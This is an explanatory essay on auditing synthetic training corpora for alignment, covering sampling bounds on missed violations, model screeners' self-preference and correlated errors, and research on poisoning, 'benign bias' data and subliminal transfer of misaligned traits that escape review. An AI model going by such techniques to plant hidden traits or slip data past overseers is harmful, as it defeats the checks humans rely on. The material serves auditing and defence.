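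### Why reading the flagged examples isn't enough

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no procedure can give a useful upper bound on missed violations if people read only flagged examples. If a procedure's bound is correct at least 95% of the time for every possible corpus, it must be correct that often for an imaginary corpus that has the same scores and the same verdicts on flagged examples as the real one, but in which every unflagged example is a violation. The only correct bound for the imaginary corpus is 9.9 million missed violations, so the procedure must return that bound at least 95% of the time. It must do the same for the real corpus, because the procedure's inputs are the same for both.

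The imaginary corpus is implausible, but the reasons for rejecting it, such as the screener's record on other data, come from outside the flagged pool. The 9,000 confirmed violations would look the same whether the screener had missed 1,000 others or 100,000.

### The price of a guarantee

People therefore have to read some unflagged examples, and the same paper proves how many. The proof extends the earlier argument about hidden violations to procedures in which people can read every flagged example without it counting toward the total, and can use each verdict to choose the next example. Let N₀ be the number of unflagged examples and m the number of misses to rule out, with a 5% risk of each kind of mistake.

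1. Run the procedure on a corpus with no missed violations. It reads some number T of unflagged examples, and it should pass the corpus at least 95% of the time.
2. Now hide m violations at random among the unflagged examples. Each example that the procedure reads has a chance of m/N₀ of being one of them, so the chance of finding any is at most mT/N₀.
3. If the procedure finds none of them, it reaches the same verdict as before, so it wrongly passes the second corpus with a probability of at least 0.95 − m × (average T)/N₀.
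4. That probability may be at most 0.05, so the average T must be at least 0.9 × N₀/m.

Any procedure for showing that fewer than 1,000 violations remain among the 9.9 million unflagged examples requires reading at least 8,910 of them on average. Plain random sampling requires reading about 3 × 9,900, or 29,700, and finding no violations. Showing the same limit for the unscreened corpus requires about 30,000 readings, so the screener reduces the reading by 1%, because it removed 1% of the corpus from the pool.

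The screener's accuracy doesn't appear in the formula, but it does affect whether the corpus passes. Before screening, a sample of 30,000 would contain about 30 violations. If the screener leaves 1,000 violations in the corpus, a sample of 29,700 contains three on average and has only a 5% chance of containing none. If it leaves 100, that chance rises to 74%. A good screener therefore makes the corpus much more likely to pass, but the test still needs almost as large a sample.

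The number of readings would fall substantially only if the screener flagged a large share of the corpus. In a worked example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, a screener flags 30% of a collection, and establishing a limit then takes 300 readings from the unflagged part instead of 431 from the whole collection. To halve the 30,000 readings, a developer would have to flag 5 million examples.

People can't read 5 million examples, but a developer can discard flagged examples unread because it can generate more. Discarding the 100,000 flagged examples would save 3,300 hours of reading but lose 91,000 compliant examples, which are unlikely to be a random selection. A screener that tends to flag anything about weapons could remove most of the conversations that teach a model to handle such requests, so the developer should count how many examples it loses under each clause.

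The figure of 29,700 also assumes that reviewers recognise every violation in the sample. If they recognise only 60%, the figure rises to about 49,500. Violations that got past a screener are probably subtler than average, so reviewers may well miss them more often than the flagged ones.

A developer unsure how many examples to flag might consider 500,000, 200,000 and 100,000. Testing all three options would normally require a correction for multiple tests, but Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a way to avoid it. The developer fixes the options and the limit on missed violations before anyone reads the sample, then tests the largest option first. It moves to a smaller one only after a pass, and stops at the first failure. Flagging fewer examples can't reduce the number of missed violations, so if one option exceeds the limit, every smaller one does too. The developer can accept an option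 that exceeds the limit only if the first such option passes its test, and the risk of that is 5%. One random sample from the 9.9 million examples outside the smallest flagged set can serve all three tests.

### Sampling in proportion to suspicion

Social media companies face a similar problem because the EU's Digital Services Act requires them to report indicators of the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2024), Wei, Zufall and Jia argue that literal accuracy is unsuitable when violations are rare. In the running example, a screener that flagged nothing would classify 99.9% of the corpus correctly. They recommend reporting precision, the share of flagged items that are violations, and recall, another name for sensitivity. Estimating recall with a plain random sample can be extremely expensive, so they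 use a classifier's scores to divide the content into strata and sample the strata at different rates.

More generally, every example can have its own chance of selection, which rises with its score. The raw share of violations in such a sample will be much too high, but the developer can correct it by weighting each example by one divided by its chance of selection, as with overlapping clauses. This works however poor the scores are, as long as the developer knows every example's chance of selection and none is zero.

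The estimate is right on average, but a single sample can be far off. Suppose reviewers read 2,000 of the 100,000 examples with high scores and 1,000 of the rest:

| Group | Examples | Read | Each violation counts as | Violations found | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | 100,000 | 2,000 | 50 | 40 | 2,000 |
| Low scores | 9,900,000 | 1,000 | 9,900 | 1 | 9,900 |

The estimated total is 11,900 violations, or 0.12% of the corpus. One example accounts for 83% of that estimate. Without it, the estimate would be 2,000, or 0.02%.

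Dropping the example as a fluke would be a mistake. Suppose the low-score group contains 1,000 violations and the high-score group 2,000, for a true total of 3,000. About nine samples in ten will contain no violation from the low-score group and give an estimate of around 2,000, while the rest will give 11,900 or more. These estimates average out to the true total, but hardly any single one is close to it. If the 1,000 low-score readings had turned up no violations, the upper bound for that group would still have been nearly 30,000, so an estimate of 2,000 would have been much less certain than it looked.

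### How Pinterest measures violating content

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system of this kind that the image-sharing site Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It estimates what share of views went to content that broke a given policy. The chance that the system selects an item is proportional to

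views × (risk score + a small constant)

where the score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models. The constant keeps items with very low scores in the running, and items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median. A language model that can also read images then labels the selected items, typically 10,000 to 100,000 a day for each policy area. The system weights the labels by the selection chances and never uses the risk score itself as a label.

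In three policy areas, sampling by views and score found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone, for the same number of labels. The team also simulated stronger preferences for high scores, using 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violations, and a sample of 10,000. Multiplying views by the score made the confidence interval 46% narrower than using views alone. Squaring the score before multiplying narrowed it by roughly another 15%. Raising the score to the fourth power increased violations to 20% of the sample, but made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few items with very large weights dominated every estimate.

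The team monitors this danger by calculating an effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. With the fourth power, the effective size was about 1% of the real sample size. By the same measure, the 3,000 readings in the table above are worth about 1,020 random ones. The scores can also get worse as content changes. When the team made the simulated scores less informative, the intervals widened by up to 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth.

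Labelling errors do more damage, because weighting can't correct them. If the true rate is 0.1%, a labeller that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of compliant items will give a measured rate of 0.19%. Dobi and colleagues therefore write their prompts to minimise false alarms, subject to a minimum sensitivity. They apply the Rogan-Gladen correction when the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured violation rate, or when the gap between the model's and people's results approaches the smallest change the system can reliably detect. People check a subsample that the system draws with the same selection probabilities, because the model may make more errors on risky or popular items than on typical ones. When the measured rate jumps, experts also recheck the violations that contributed most to it.

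A developer should adopt that last rule whether people or a model label the sample. If the low-score violation in the table is a reviewer's mistake, it adds 9,900 violations to the estimate. The rest of Pinterest's system applies less directly. Pinterest mainly wants to notice changes from week to week, and a steady labelling error largely cancels out when weeks are compared. A developer deciding whether to train on a single corpus needs an accurate estimate of how common violations are in it.

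### Relying on the screener's measured sensitivity

The developer can estimate the number of misses with much less human reading by planting 500 known violations in the corpus before running the screener. If the screener flags 450 of them, its sensitivity is about 90%. The 9,000 violations that people confirmed should then be about 90% of the total, which leaves about 1,000 missed, or about 1,300 at most after allowing for chance in the test. People only have to check that the planted examples are real violations, which takes 17 hours instead of the 990 hours needed to read 29,700 examples.

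This doesn't contradict the lower bound, which applies to guarantees that hold wherever the violations are. The screening method assumes that the screener catches real violations as often as planted ones, but planted violations tend to be easier to spot. Testing the screener on the 9,000 confirmed violations wouldn't show how many real ones it misses, because those are all violations it caught. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require the test set to be a random draw from all violations, caught or not. A random sample of 3,000 examples would contain only about three violations.

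They also describe a stress test, in which the developer rewords known violations and checks whether the screener still flags them. Suppose the developer randomly picks one rewording of each of 300 violations, and the screener flags all 300. Then the average miss rate for such rewordings is at most 1.2%, at 97.5% confidence. This bound holds only if the 300 violations are a random sample of all violations, and it applies only to the developer's method of rewording.

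How much this matters depends on why the screener misses violations. If the misses are occasional lapses, planted violations should give a reasonable estimate of their number. If the screener misreads a clause, it will miss every violation that follows from that misreading. Suppose the generator misread a clause in 50,000 examples and the screener misreads it the same way. The test with planted violations would still give an estimate of about 1,000 misses, when the true number is 51,000.

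A random sample of 3,000 unflagged examples would reveal a blind spot of that size, because it would contain about 15 of the missed violations. If people found none, the number of misses would be below about 9,900. It therefore seems sensible to estimate the scattered misses with planted violations and to look for large blind spots by reading a few thousand random unflagged examples. Smaller blind spots, such as a misreading that affected 250 examples, would probably still go unnoticed.

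### Screeners that favour related models

A screener seems most likely to share the generator's misreadings if the two models are related. *Preference Leakage* (2025) distinguishes three relationships between a model that generates data and one that judges it. They can be the same model, one can be a further-trained version of the other or have been trained on its outputs, or both can belong to one family, such as different versions of GPT. Lowet and Kurzeja's pipeline has the closest of these relationships, since the same model writes and scores the text.

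In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested judges on a task much like checking clauses. Twelve models gave yes-or-no verdicts on whether answers met specific requirements, such as containing no commas, and a program determined the right verdict. For requirements that an answer had failed, they compared how often each judge wrongly passed its own answers with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. Eleven of the 12 judges wrongly passed their own answers more often, though the difference was statistically significant for only two. In the clearest case, Qwen 3 235B was 30% more likely to pass its own failures than those of unrelated models. At that ratio, a screener that missed 10% of an unrelated generator's violations would miss 13% of its own.

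The bias was much larger when the requirement was that a piece of code pass a test. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. It gave the right verdict 97% of the time overall, so its error rate on the unrelated models' failing code was probably very low. Still, the code result may better indicate what happens when a model misreads a clause. A stray comma is usually a slip, but a model that misunderstood a problem when it wrote a program could easily misunderstand it again when it checks the program.

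Hiding which model wrote an answer doesn't seem to do much to stop model judges from favouring their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge of medical answers ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Revealing the models' identities slightly reduced the effect, so the judges weren't simply responding to a name.

The favouritism extends beyond a model's own family. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark answers to difficult questions without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the team controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama-3.1-70B had done better on a multiple-choice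 version of the questions.

### Whether a screener from another family helps

Choosing a screener from another company avoids direct favouritism, but models from different companies still share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random guesses. Coming from the same company raised that rate by only about 7 percentage points. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they were from different companies.

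Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked several models which of two answers was better and measured how strongly their errors were correlated, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average correlation was 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models and 0.42 among leading models from different companies. Among GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, it was 0.56. The leading models' errors correlated at only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models, but the small models were wrong about a third of the time.

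These correlations show roughly how much a second screener could add. Suppose two screeners miss shares a and b of the violations, and their errors have correlation ρ. The share that both miss is

ab + ρ × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

The table assumes that the first screener misses 10% of the 10,000 violations, that people read anything either screener flags, and that the correlations from Hossain and colleagues also apply to missed violations. Nobody has tested the last assumption.

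| Second screener | Its own miss rate | Correlation with the first | Violations that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1,000 |
| Leading model, same company | 10% | 0.40 | 460 |
| Leading model, another company | 10% | 0.42 | 480 |
| One of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, paired with another | 10% | 0.56 | 600 |
| Small open-weight model | 34% | 0.07 | 440 |
| Model with unrelated errors | 10% | 0 | 100 |

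Adding a second leading model removes about half of the misses, and which company made it makes little difference. If the models' errors were unrelated, it would remove nine tenths. The small model removes about as many misses as a second leading model, but if it also misjudges a third of the compliant examples, it will flag over 3 million of them.

The true correlations may be lower than these figures, because when a benchmark's answer is wrong, every model that answers correctly appears to make the same error. Forecasting has a similar problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but an event nobody could foresee would produce matching errors even in unrelated forecasters.

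Adding more models gives diminishing returns. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. A majority vote of the nine models was no better than the best single model. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on less than one item.

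For screening, a developer would do better to have people read every example on which the models disagree. On Kohli's items, people would have had to read 68%, and the models would have been unanimously wrong on another 2.9%. The test deliberately included many ambiguous sentences, so the models should disagree less often on an ordinary corpus.

None of these experiments measured whether a generator and a screener misread the same clause of a specification. Using a screener from a different family may reduce shared misreadings more than the correlations suggest, since models from three companies often disagreed about OpenAI's Model Spec when Zhang and colleagues tested them. A developer should probably use a screener from another family, but shouldn't treat its agreement with the generator as independent evidence. Examples that reflect a misreading both models share will be in the pool that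 neither objects to, so the people who read the random sample from that pool should work from the specification itself, without seeing either model's explanation of why an example complies.

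## Why systematic slants pass random human review

A random sample can expose a misreading that the generator and the screener share, as long as reviewers can recognise a violation in a single example. They can miss a slant, which is a consistent tilt in one direction, because only a few hundred examples have it, because each example is acceptable on its own, or because nothing in the text reveals it. Reading more examples helps only in the first case, and even then it can take years of work.

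### A slant in one rare topic

Suppose 400 of the 10 million examples are about disputes over rental deposits, and in all 400 the assistant nudges the tenant to give up the money. The specification requires balanced advice, so each of these answers is a mild violation. The pattern is a concentrated slant, meaning a consistent departure from the specification confined to one rare topic, template or condition.

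A random sample of 3,000 examples contains 0.12 slanted answers on average. It has an 11% chance of containing at least one and a 0.7% chance of containing at least two.

| Examples read | Reading time | Chance of at least one slanted answer | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 100 hours | 11% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 333 hours | 33% | 6% |
| 30,000 | 1,000 hours | 70% | 34% |
| 75,000 | 2,500 hours | 95% | 80% |
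| 120,000 | 4,000 hours | 99% | 95% |

A reviewer who reads one of these answers sees an assistant being a little hard on one tenant, which looks like an isolated slip. The low-prevalence effect makes the reviewer less likely to flag it at all. Suspecting a pattern takes at least two such answers, and one person would have to read about 120,000 answers, or two years of work, for a 95% chance of seeing two. If the corpus has an overall violation rate of 0.1%, the reviewer will also have found about 120 other violations by then, and will have to notice that a few of the milder ones share the same slant. If ten people split the reading, any two slanted answers have only a one in ten chance of reaching the same person.

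Reviewers can learn more from a single slanted answer by tracing its cause, as auditors do. Reading 20 neighbouring examples from the same subtype would expose the slant within an hour. Reviewers could also sort the corpus by topic and read two examples from each. With 25,000 topics of 400 examples each, this would take 50,000 readings and would be certain to put two answers from any slanted topic side by side. But both methods work only if the slant follows a boundary that somebody recorded. A slant that appears whenever the user mentions being a student would be spread thinly over many topics and subtypes.

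### What a model learns about that topic

The 400 violations make up 0.004% of the corpus, one twenty-fifth of a 0.1% limit. That percentage greatly understates their likely effect, because nearly all of the corpus has nothing to do with deposits and so does little to counteract the slant in training. The model's answers about deposits probably depend mostly on the examples about deposits, which all slant the same way.

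Now suppose that 39,600 of the other examples also dealt with deposits and gave balanced advice. The corpus-wide rate would still be 0.004%, but the model would train on 99 balanced answers for every slanted one. The developer therefore can't distinguish the two cases from the corpus-wide rate.

The poisonous fish recipes described earlier show how this can happen, because none of the harmless recipes around them involved fish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* also supports this. Its 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect on models of very different sizes, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The bad examples in both studies were deliberate and far more blatant than a nudge about a deposit, so a mild slant may need more than a few hundred examples to have an effect.

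A slant's share of the corpus is also a poor guide to how often users will meet it, because the number of examples about deposits depends on the generator's list of topics rather than on how often users ask about them. A topic that accounts for 1 in 25,000 examples could easily account for 1 in 1,000 real conversations.

### A lean that breaks no clause

A diffuse slant is a consistent tilt across many examples, each of which is acceptable when judged alone. Suppose the corpus consists of preference pairs in which both answers comply with every clause, but one is warmer and the other plainer. The specification doesn't say which is better, so the generator can mark either as preferred without breaking a rule. If it picks the warmer answer 53% of the time instead of 50%, the corpus leans towards warmth without containing any violations.

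A pass-or-fail check can't detect this lean. Its power, the probability that it detects a real fault, is no better than chance at any sample size. If one corpus has a 50% preference for warmth and another has 53%, a perfect reviewer passes every pair in both. Any decision rule based on those verdicts, whether an acceptance plan or an upper bound, therefore gives the same result for both. The same problem remains with imperfect reviewers. If they wrongly flag 1% of compliant pairs, they will flag about 30 in a sample of 3,000 from either corpus.

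Reading more pairs only tightens the upper bound on a violation rate that is already zero. Even a review of all 10 million pairs would show only that there are no violations, and that would be true even if the warmer answer had won every time.

Adding a clause to the rules doesn't solve the problem either, because no single pair can break a rule that warm answers should win about half the time. Reviewers would have to record whether the warmer answer won instead of whether the pair complied. With about 2,200 pairs, they could then tell a 53% win rate from 50% four times out of five. Many samples that found nothing were larger than that. But reviewers would first have to think of checking for warmth, and a corpus can lean in many other ways.

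### How training can enlarge a small lean

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work out what a shift from 50% to 53% could do. They are concerned with human raters whose judgements change under stress, but the arithmetic is the same for a model that labels the pairs:

1. A fifth of the labels come from raters whose preference has shifted by 15 percentage points. The average preference in the data shifts by 0.2 × 0.15, or 3 points.
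2. A reward model learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer raters prefer. For evenly matched answers the difference should be zero. With a 53% preference it becomes ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12.
3. The main model then trains to produce answers with high scores, subject to a penalty of strength λ for departing from its original behaviour. If this training reaches its ideal end point, the odds of the favoured answer rise by a factor of e^(0.12/λ).

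The result depends heavily on the penalty. The table starts from two answers that the model was equally likely to give.

| Penalty strength λ | Odds of the warmer answer multiplied by | Share of warmer answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% |
| 0.16 | 2.1 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.04 | 20 | 95% |

Penalties this small are realistic. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) used 0.04 and 0.16 in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, with a method that trains directly on preference pairs. The table describes an ideal end point that real training may not reach. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the 3-point shift as an illustration and have not measured one in real labels.

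Their calculation also shows why a lean matters more than ordinary labelling errors. Independent errors that are equally likely in both directions cancel out as labels accumulate, but a lean stays the same size. With 10 million labels, chance would move an even split by only about 0.02 percentage points. A 3-point lean therefore stands out in the training data, even though a person reading one pair at a time can't see it. Comparing raters may not reveal it either, because people who work under the same conditions can lean the same way.

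Real preference data contains systematic slants. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used technical jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The paper then tested preference models on answers rewritten to differ mainly in one such feature, and the models picked the version with a list 89.5% of the time.

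People liked many of those lists too, so that figure partly reflects their taste. The exaggeration is clearer with jargon, where the reward models' rankings differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs, although the training labels had favoured jargon only slightly. The study doesn't prove that the labels caused this, and commercial models used as judges had biases of their own. But further training on pairs that penalised these features cut the average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, so the data probably had some influence.

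### Harmless-looking answers that changed a preference

*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest shift, using what it calls "benign bias" data. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on 8,747 answers to everyday requests. Another model had written these answers under an instruction to admire Ronald Reagan, and filters had removed anything that seemed to refer to him. For example, the answer to a request for a rhyme scheme was "AAB". Qwen3-14B named Reagan as its favourite leader 9.4% of the time before training and 98.4% of the time afterwards. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o detected the bias in the training data, although the researchers had told GPT-4o what to look for.

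The other datasets had weaker or unexpected effects. A preference for pandas rose from 13.4% to 30%, and one for the United Kingdom rose from 5.4% to 11.2%. A preference for New York City, which was supposed to rise, fell from 75.8% to 3.4%. It fell further, to 0.8%, after training on comparison data without the bias, so some of these changes come from the training itself rather than the bias. The Reagan result shows how large a shift can be, but it isn't typical.

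How harmless such data looks is also disputed. Feng and colleagues report that later work on the same kind of data found subtle traces of the preference, which people and AI judges could often identify. Someone who read enough of these answers and asked what their writer admired might therefore have worked it out. But a reviewer checking for violations has no reason to ask, because a slightly upbeat tone doesn't break any rule.

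### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In other experiments, the text seems to contain no clue for a reader to find. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes "subliminal learning", in which a "student" model acquires a trait by training on unrelated text written by a "teacher" model that has the trait. In one case, a teacher that preferred owls wrote only lists of numbers. After training on them, the student chose owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

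Harmful traits can pass in the same way. One teacher had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. A student trained on its number lists gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, roughly ten times the rate of the control models. Another student was trained on the same teacher's worked solutions to school maths problems, after the team had removed wrong answers and any sign of misalignment. About 8% of this student's answers were still misaligned, including some that recommended murder, compared with less than 1% for controls.

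Neither a larger sample nor recording something other than pass or fail would help, because reviewers could read every number in the file and find nothing wrong to record. When Cloud and colleagues put the owl data and similar sets in the prompt of the same kind of model as the student, instead of training it on them, the model's preferences did not change.

Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose the teacher and the student start with identical weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. A small change to the teacher's weights that gives it a trait also slightly alters its output on every other subject. If the student then takes a small training step towards imitating that output, its weights move partly in the direction of the teacher's change, except in a rare special case, and never against it. The proof applies whatever the text is about, but it requires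 identical starting weights.

Keeping the meaning of the text the same doesn't block the effect. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had a model with a favourite animal reword ordinary sentences as faithfully as possible, and an AI judge discarded rewordings that changed the meaning. Training on the remaining rewordings increased the student's preference for dolphins by 19 percentage points and for eagles by 11, compared with training on rewordings from a neutral model. The increase for dolphins was still 18 points when the sentences insulted dolphins, for example by calling them vicious bullies.

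These results are uneven. Elephants and wolves gained only two or three points, and the change for owls was not statistically significant. The team used one small model as both teacher and student. People inspected rewordings that a second AI judge had flagged and found nine that softened or reversed an insult, but they did not check the accuracy of the rewordings overall. The finding still matters for alignment corpora, because pipelines such as the one behind "difficult advice" end with a model rewriting each answer. That step may bring the answer closer to the specification while adding traces of the rewriting model's traits.

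### Traits that pass through selection

A model can also pass on a trait by choosing examples that it did not write. Feng and colleagues had a small model score the pairs in existing preference datasets by how well they agreed with an instruction to love owls, and kept the highest-scoring pairs. Under some training settings, a copy of the model trained on those pairs put owls into its stories more often. Each pair came from ordinary data and the slant was in the selection, so a reviewer would have had no more reason to reject a chosen pair than one left out. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, recovered hidden instructions from pairs chosen this way, but they did so by analysing the set as a whole.

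The labels on the pairs can have the same effect. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz et al., 2026), a neutral model wrote pairs of number lists, and a judge model with a preference for a particular animal chose the better list in each pair. Training the neutral model on these labels increased its preference for that animal, and training it on the reversed labels reduced it. The experiment covered three animals and one small model, and the result for pandas was weak. The judge's choices came from its internal probabilities rather than written verdicts.

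Developers routinely have models score a corpus and discard the low-scoring examples. This is also selection. None of these experiments tested an ordinary quality filter, and a filter that removes only a few per cent of the examples can slant the corpus less than one that keeps only the closest matches to an instruction. But checking that each remaining example is compliant can't rule out a slant.

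### When hidden transfer is weak or absent

Hidden traits don't pass reliably from one kind of model to another. Cloud and colleagues found transfer between models with the same starting weights and almost none between mismatched ones, except for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly share a starting point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found weaker effects between different models, and no transfer of some preferences, such as those for frogs and giraffes, even within one model. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports statistically significant transfer through number lists between small models from two different families, and Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different models. Generating the data with a model from another family therefore probably reduces the risk without removing it. It doesn't reduce the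 risk from a slant that is visible across many examples, because any model can learn that kind of slant.

The effect also depends on how the developer trains the student. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of an adapter, a small add-on that leaves the original weights unchanged. They found no effect at all in Llama 3.1. The effect was also fragile in models that did show it. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about animals when it had the same system prompt as in training, compared with 13% when it had no system prompt and 9% before training.

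Feng and colleagues confirmed part of this result and overturned the rest. They trained student models on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. A student named cats as its favourite animal 3% of the time when they trained all its weights, and 87% of the time when they trained only the smallest adapter. But with 500,000 different lists, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a smaller set many times did not have the same effect. A developer with 10 million examples therefore can't rely on training all the weights to prevent the transfer, at least if most of the corpus comes from one generator with the trait.

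They also found that a stronger penalty for departing from the original behaviour made some hidden preferences transfer more strongly. The same penalty limits the growth of a visible lean in the earlier table, so a training setting that protects against one slant may make the other worse.

### Whether a slant too small to notice can matter

A developer might argue that a slant careful people can't see must be too slight to do much harm, and many of the results fit this view. The rewordings did not reliably pass on a love of owls. A love of frogs or giraffes failed to transfer, and Llama 3.1 acquired no slant. Most of the successful experiments concern favourite animals and leaders, which are simpler than the behaviour a specification governs. Nearly all of them also trained on slanted data alone, and the Reagan study leaves mixtures with ordinary data to future work. In a corpus of 10 million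 examples, its 8,747 Reagan answers would make up less than 0.1%, and nobody has shown that they would still have an effect.

But training adds up small, consistent differences over the whole corpus, while a reviewer judges each example separately and forgets most of them. The experiments suggest that what a person can notice in one example is only loosely related to what a model can learn from all of them. Kaplan detected no change when the model reasoned first, even though three quarters of the training answers gave blatantly harmful advice, while the Reagan answers passed the filters and moved a preference by 89 points.

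The objection to mixtures is also weaker when the slant comes from the generator. Good batches dilute a bad one, but if one model writes or rewrites the whole corpus, its habits can affect all 10 million examples. Data in which every example has the same slant is then a fairly realistic test, at least when the generator and the student share a base model. The most worrying result of this kind is that models gave misaligned answers after training on filtered maths solutions, because misalignment and maths solutions are less artificial than a love of owls and lists of numbers.

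## Tests that find slants in the corpus as a whole

Reviewers still read preference pairs one at a time and record which answer won, but the pass-or-fail judgment applies to a rate across the whole corpus, such as how often the warmer answer wins.

### The sample needed for a named slant

Suppose the warmer answer should win half the time, and its true share differs from 50% by d. In a random sample of n pairs, chance typically moves the share by about 0.5/√n. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real lean, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The sample this takes is about

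n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / 2)² / d² = 1.96 / d²

where the 1.96 in the brackets comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. (It is a coincidence that the result is also 1.96.) Telling 52% from 50% therefore takes about 4,900 pairs, and telling 51% from 50% takes about 19,600. Halving the lean quadruples the sample, whereas halving a tolerable violation rate only doubles it.

A developer who tests 1,000 candidate slants this way should expect about 50 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction lowers the false-alarm risk for each test to 0.005%, which changes the 1.96 in the brackets to 4.06.

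| True share | Pairs needed for one named slant | Pairs needed when testing 1,000 slants |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 780 | 2,400 |
| 53% | 2,200 | 6,700 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 15,000 |
| 51% | 19,600 | 60,000 |

A thousand tests need only about three times the sample of one test, because every pair can be used in all of them. Recording 1,000 features for each of 15,000 pairs is too much work to do by hand, but software can do it, using a program for features such as the number of lists and a model for those that need judgment, such as warmth.

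The model doesn't have to be very accurate. If it picks out the warmer answer correctly 90% of the time, whether that answer won or lost, a true share of 52% appears as 51.6%, and the required sample rises from 4,900 to about 7,700. Counting rare violations requires much more accuracy, since a judge that wrongly flagged 1% of compliant examples was nearly useless for it. The model shouldn't be shown which answer won, because a tendency to call winners warm would create a false lean.

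A model can also read all 10 million pairs. With that many pairs, a share of 50.1% would be statistically significant even among 1,000 candidates, so a lean can be significant but too small to matter. The developer has to decide beforehand how large a lean is worth correcting.

A slant concentrated in one topic takes far fewer readings to detect if someone tests that topic separately. If advice about rental deposits ought to favour tenants and landlords equally often, six answers out of six would fall on the same side by chance about 3% of the time. With 25,000 topics to test and a Bonferroni correction, a topic would need 20 answers out of 20 on the same side to reach significance. Twenty answers on each topic makes 500,000 readings, which is too many for people but feasible for a model.

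### Matched pairs

A more direct test is to change one attribute of a prompt and check whether the answer changes. The developer writes each prompt in two versions that differ only in, say, a politician's party, a user's nationality or the company that made a product, then runs both through the whole pipeline, including the final rewriting.

For example, 2,000 prompts might each ask for an assessment of a politician's proposal, once with the politician in party A and once in party B. Reviewers read the answers with the party names masked and record whether each answer is favourable.

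| | Favourable for party B | Not favourable for party B |
|---|---|---|
| **Favourable for party A** | 520 | 100 |
| **Not favourable for party A** | 60 | 1,320 |

The answers are favourable 31% of the time for party A and 29% for party B. In 1,840 of the pairs both versions got the same verdict, so those pairs don't show a lean either way. If the party made no difference, the other 160 should split roughly 80 to 80, but they split 100 to 60. McNemar's test, the standard method for such data, squares the difference and divides by the total:

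(100 − 60)² / (100 + 60) = 10

A value this high comes up by chance about 0.16% of the time, so the generator very probably favours party A. If the same 31% and 29% had come from two sets of 2,000 unrelated prompts, the difference would have been unremarkable, since one that large comes up by chance 17% of the time. Detecting a two-point gap with 80% power takes about 1,600 matched pairs, or about 8,200 answers per party without matching.

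Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used this test on seven models that made decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions. In one comparison, they added a sentence about the applicant's religion to 2,500 loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it seldom gave religion as a reason. Someone reading those decisions one at a time would usually have seen only arguments about debt and income.

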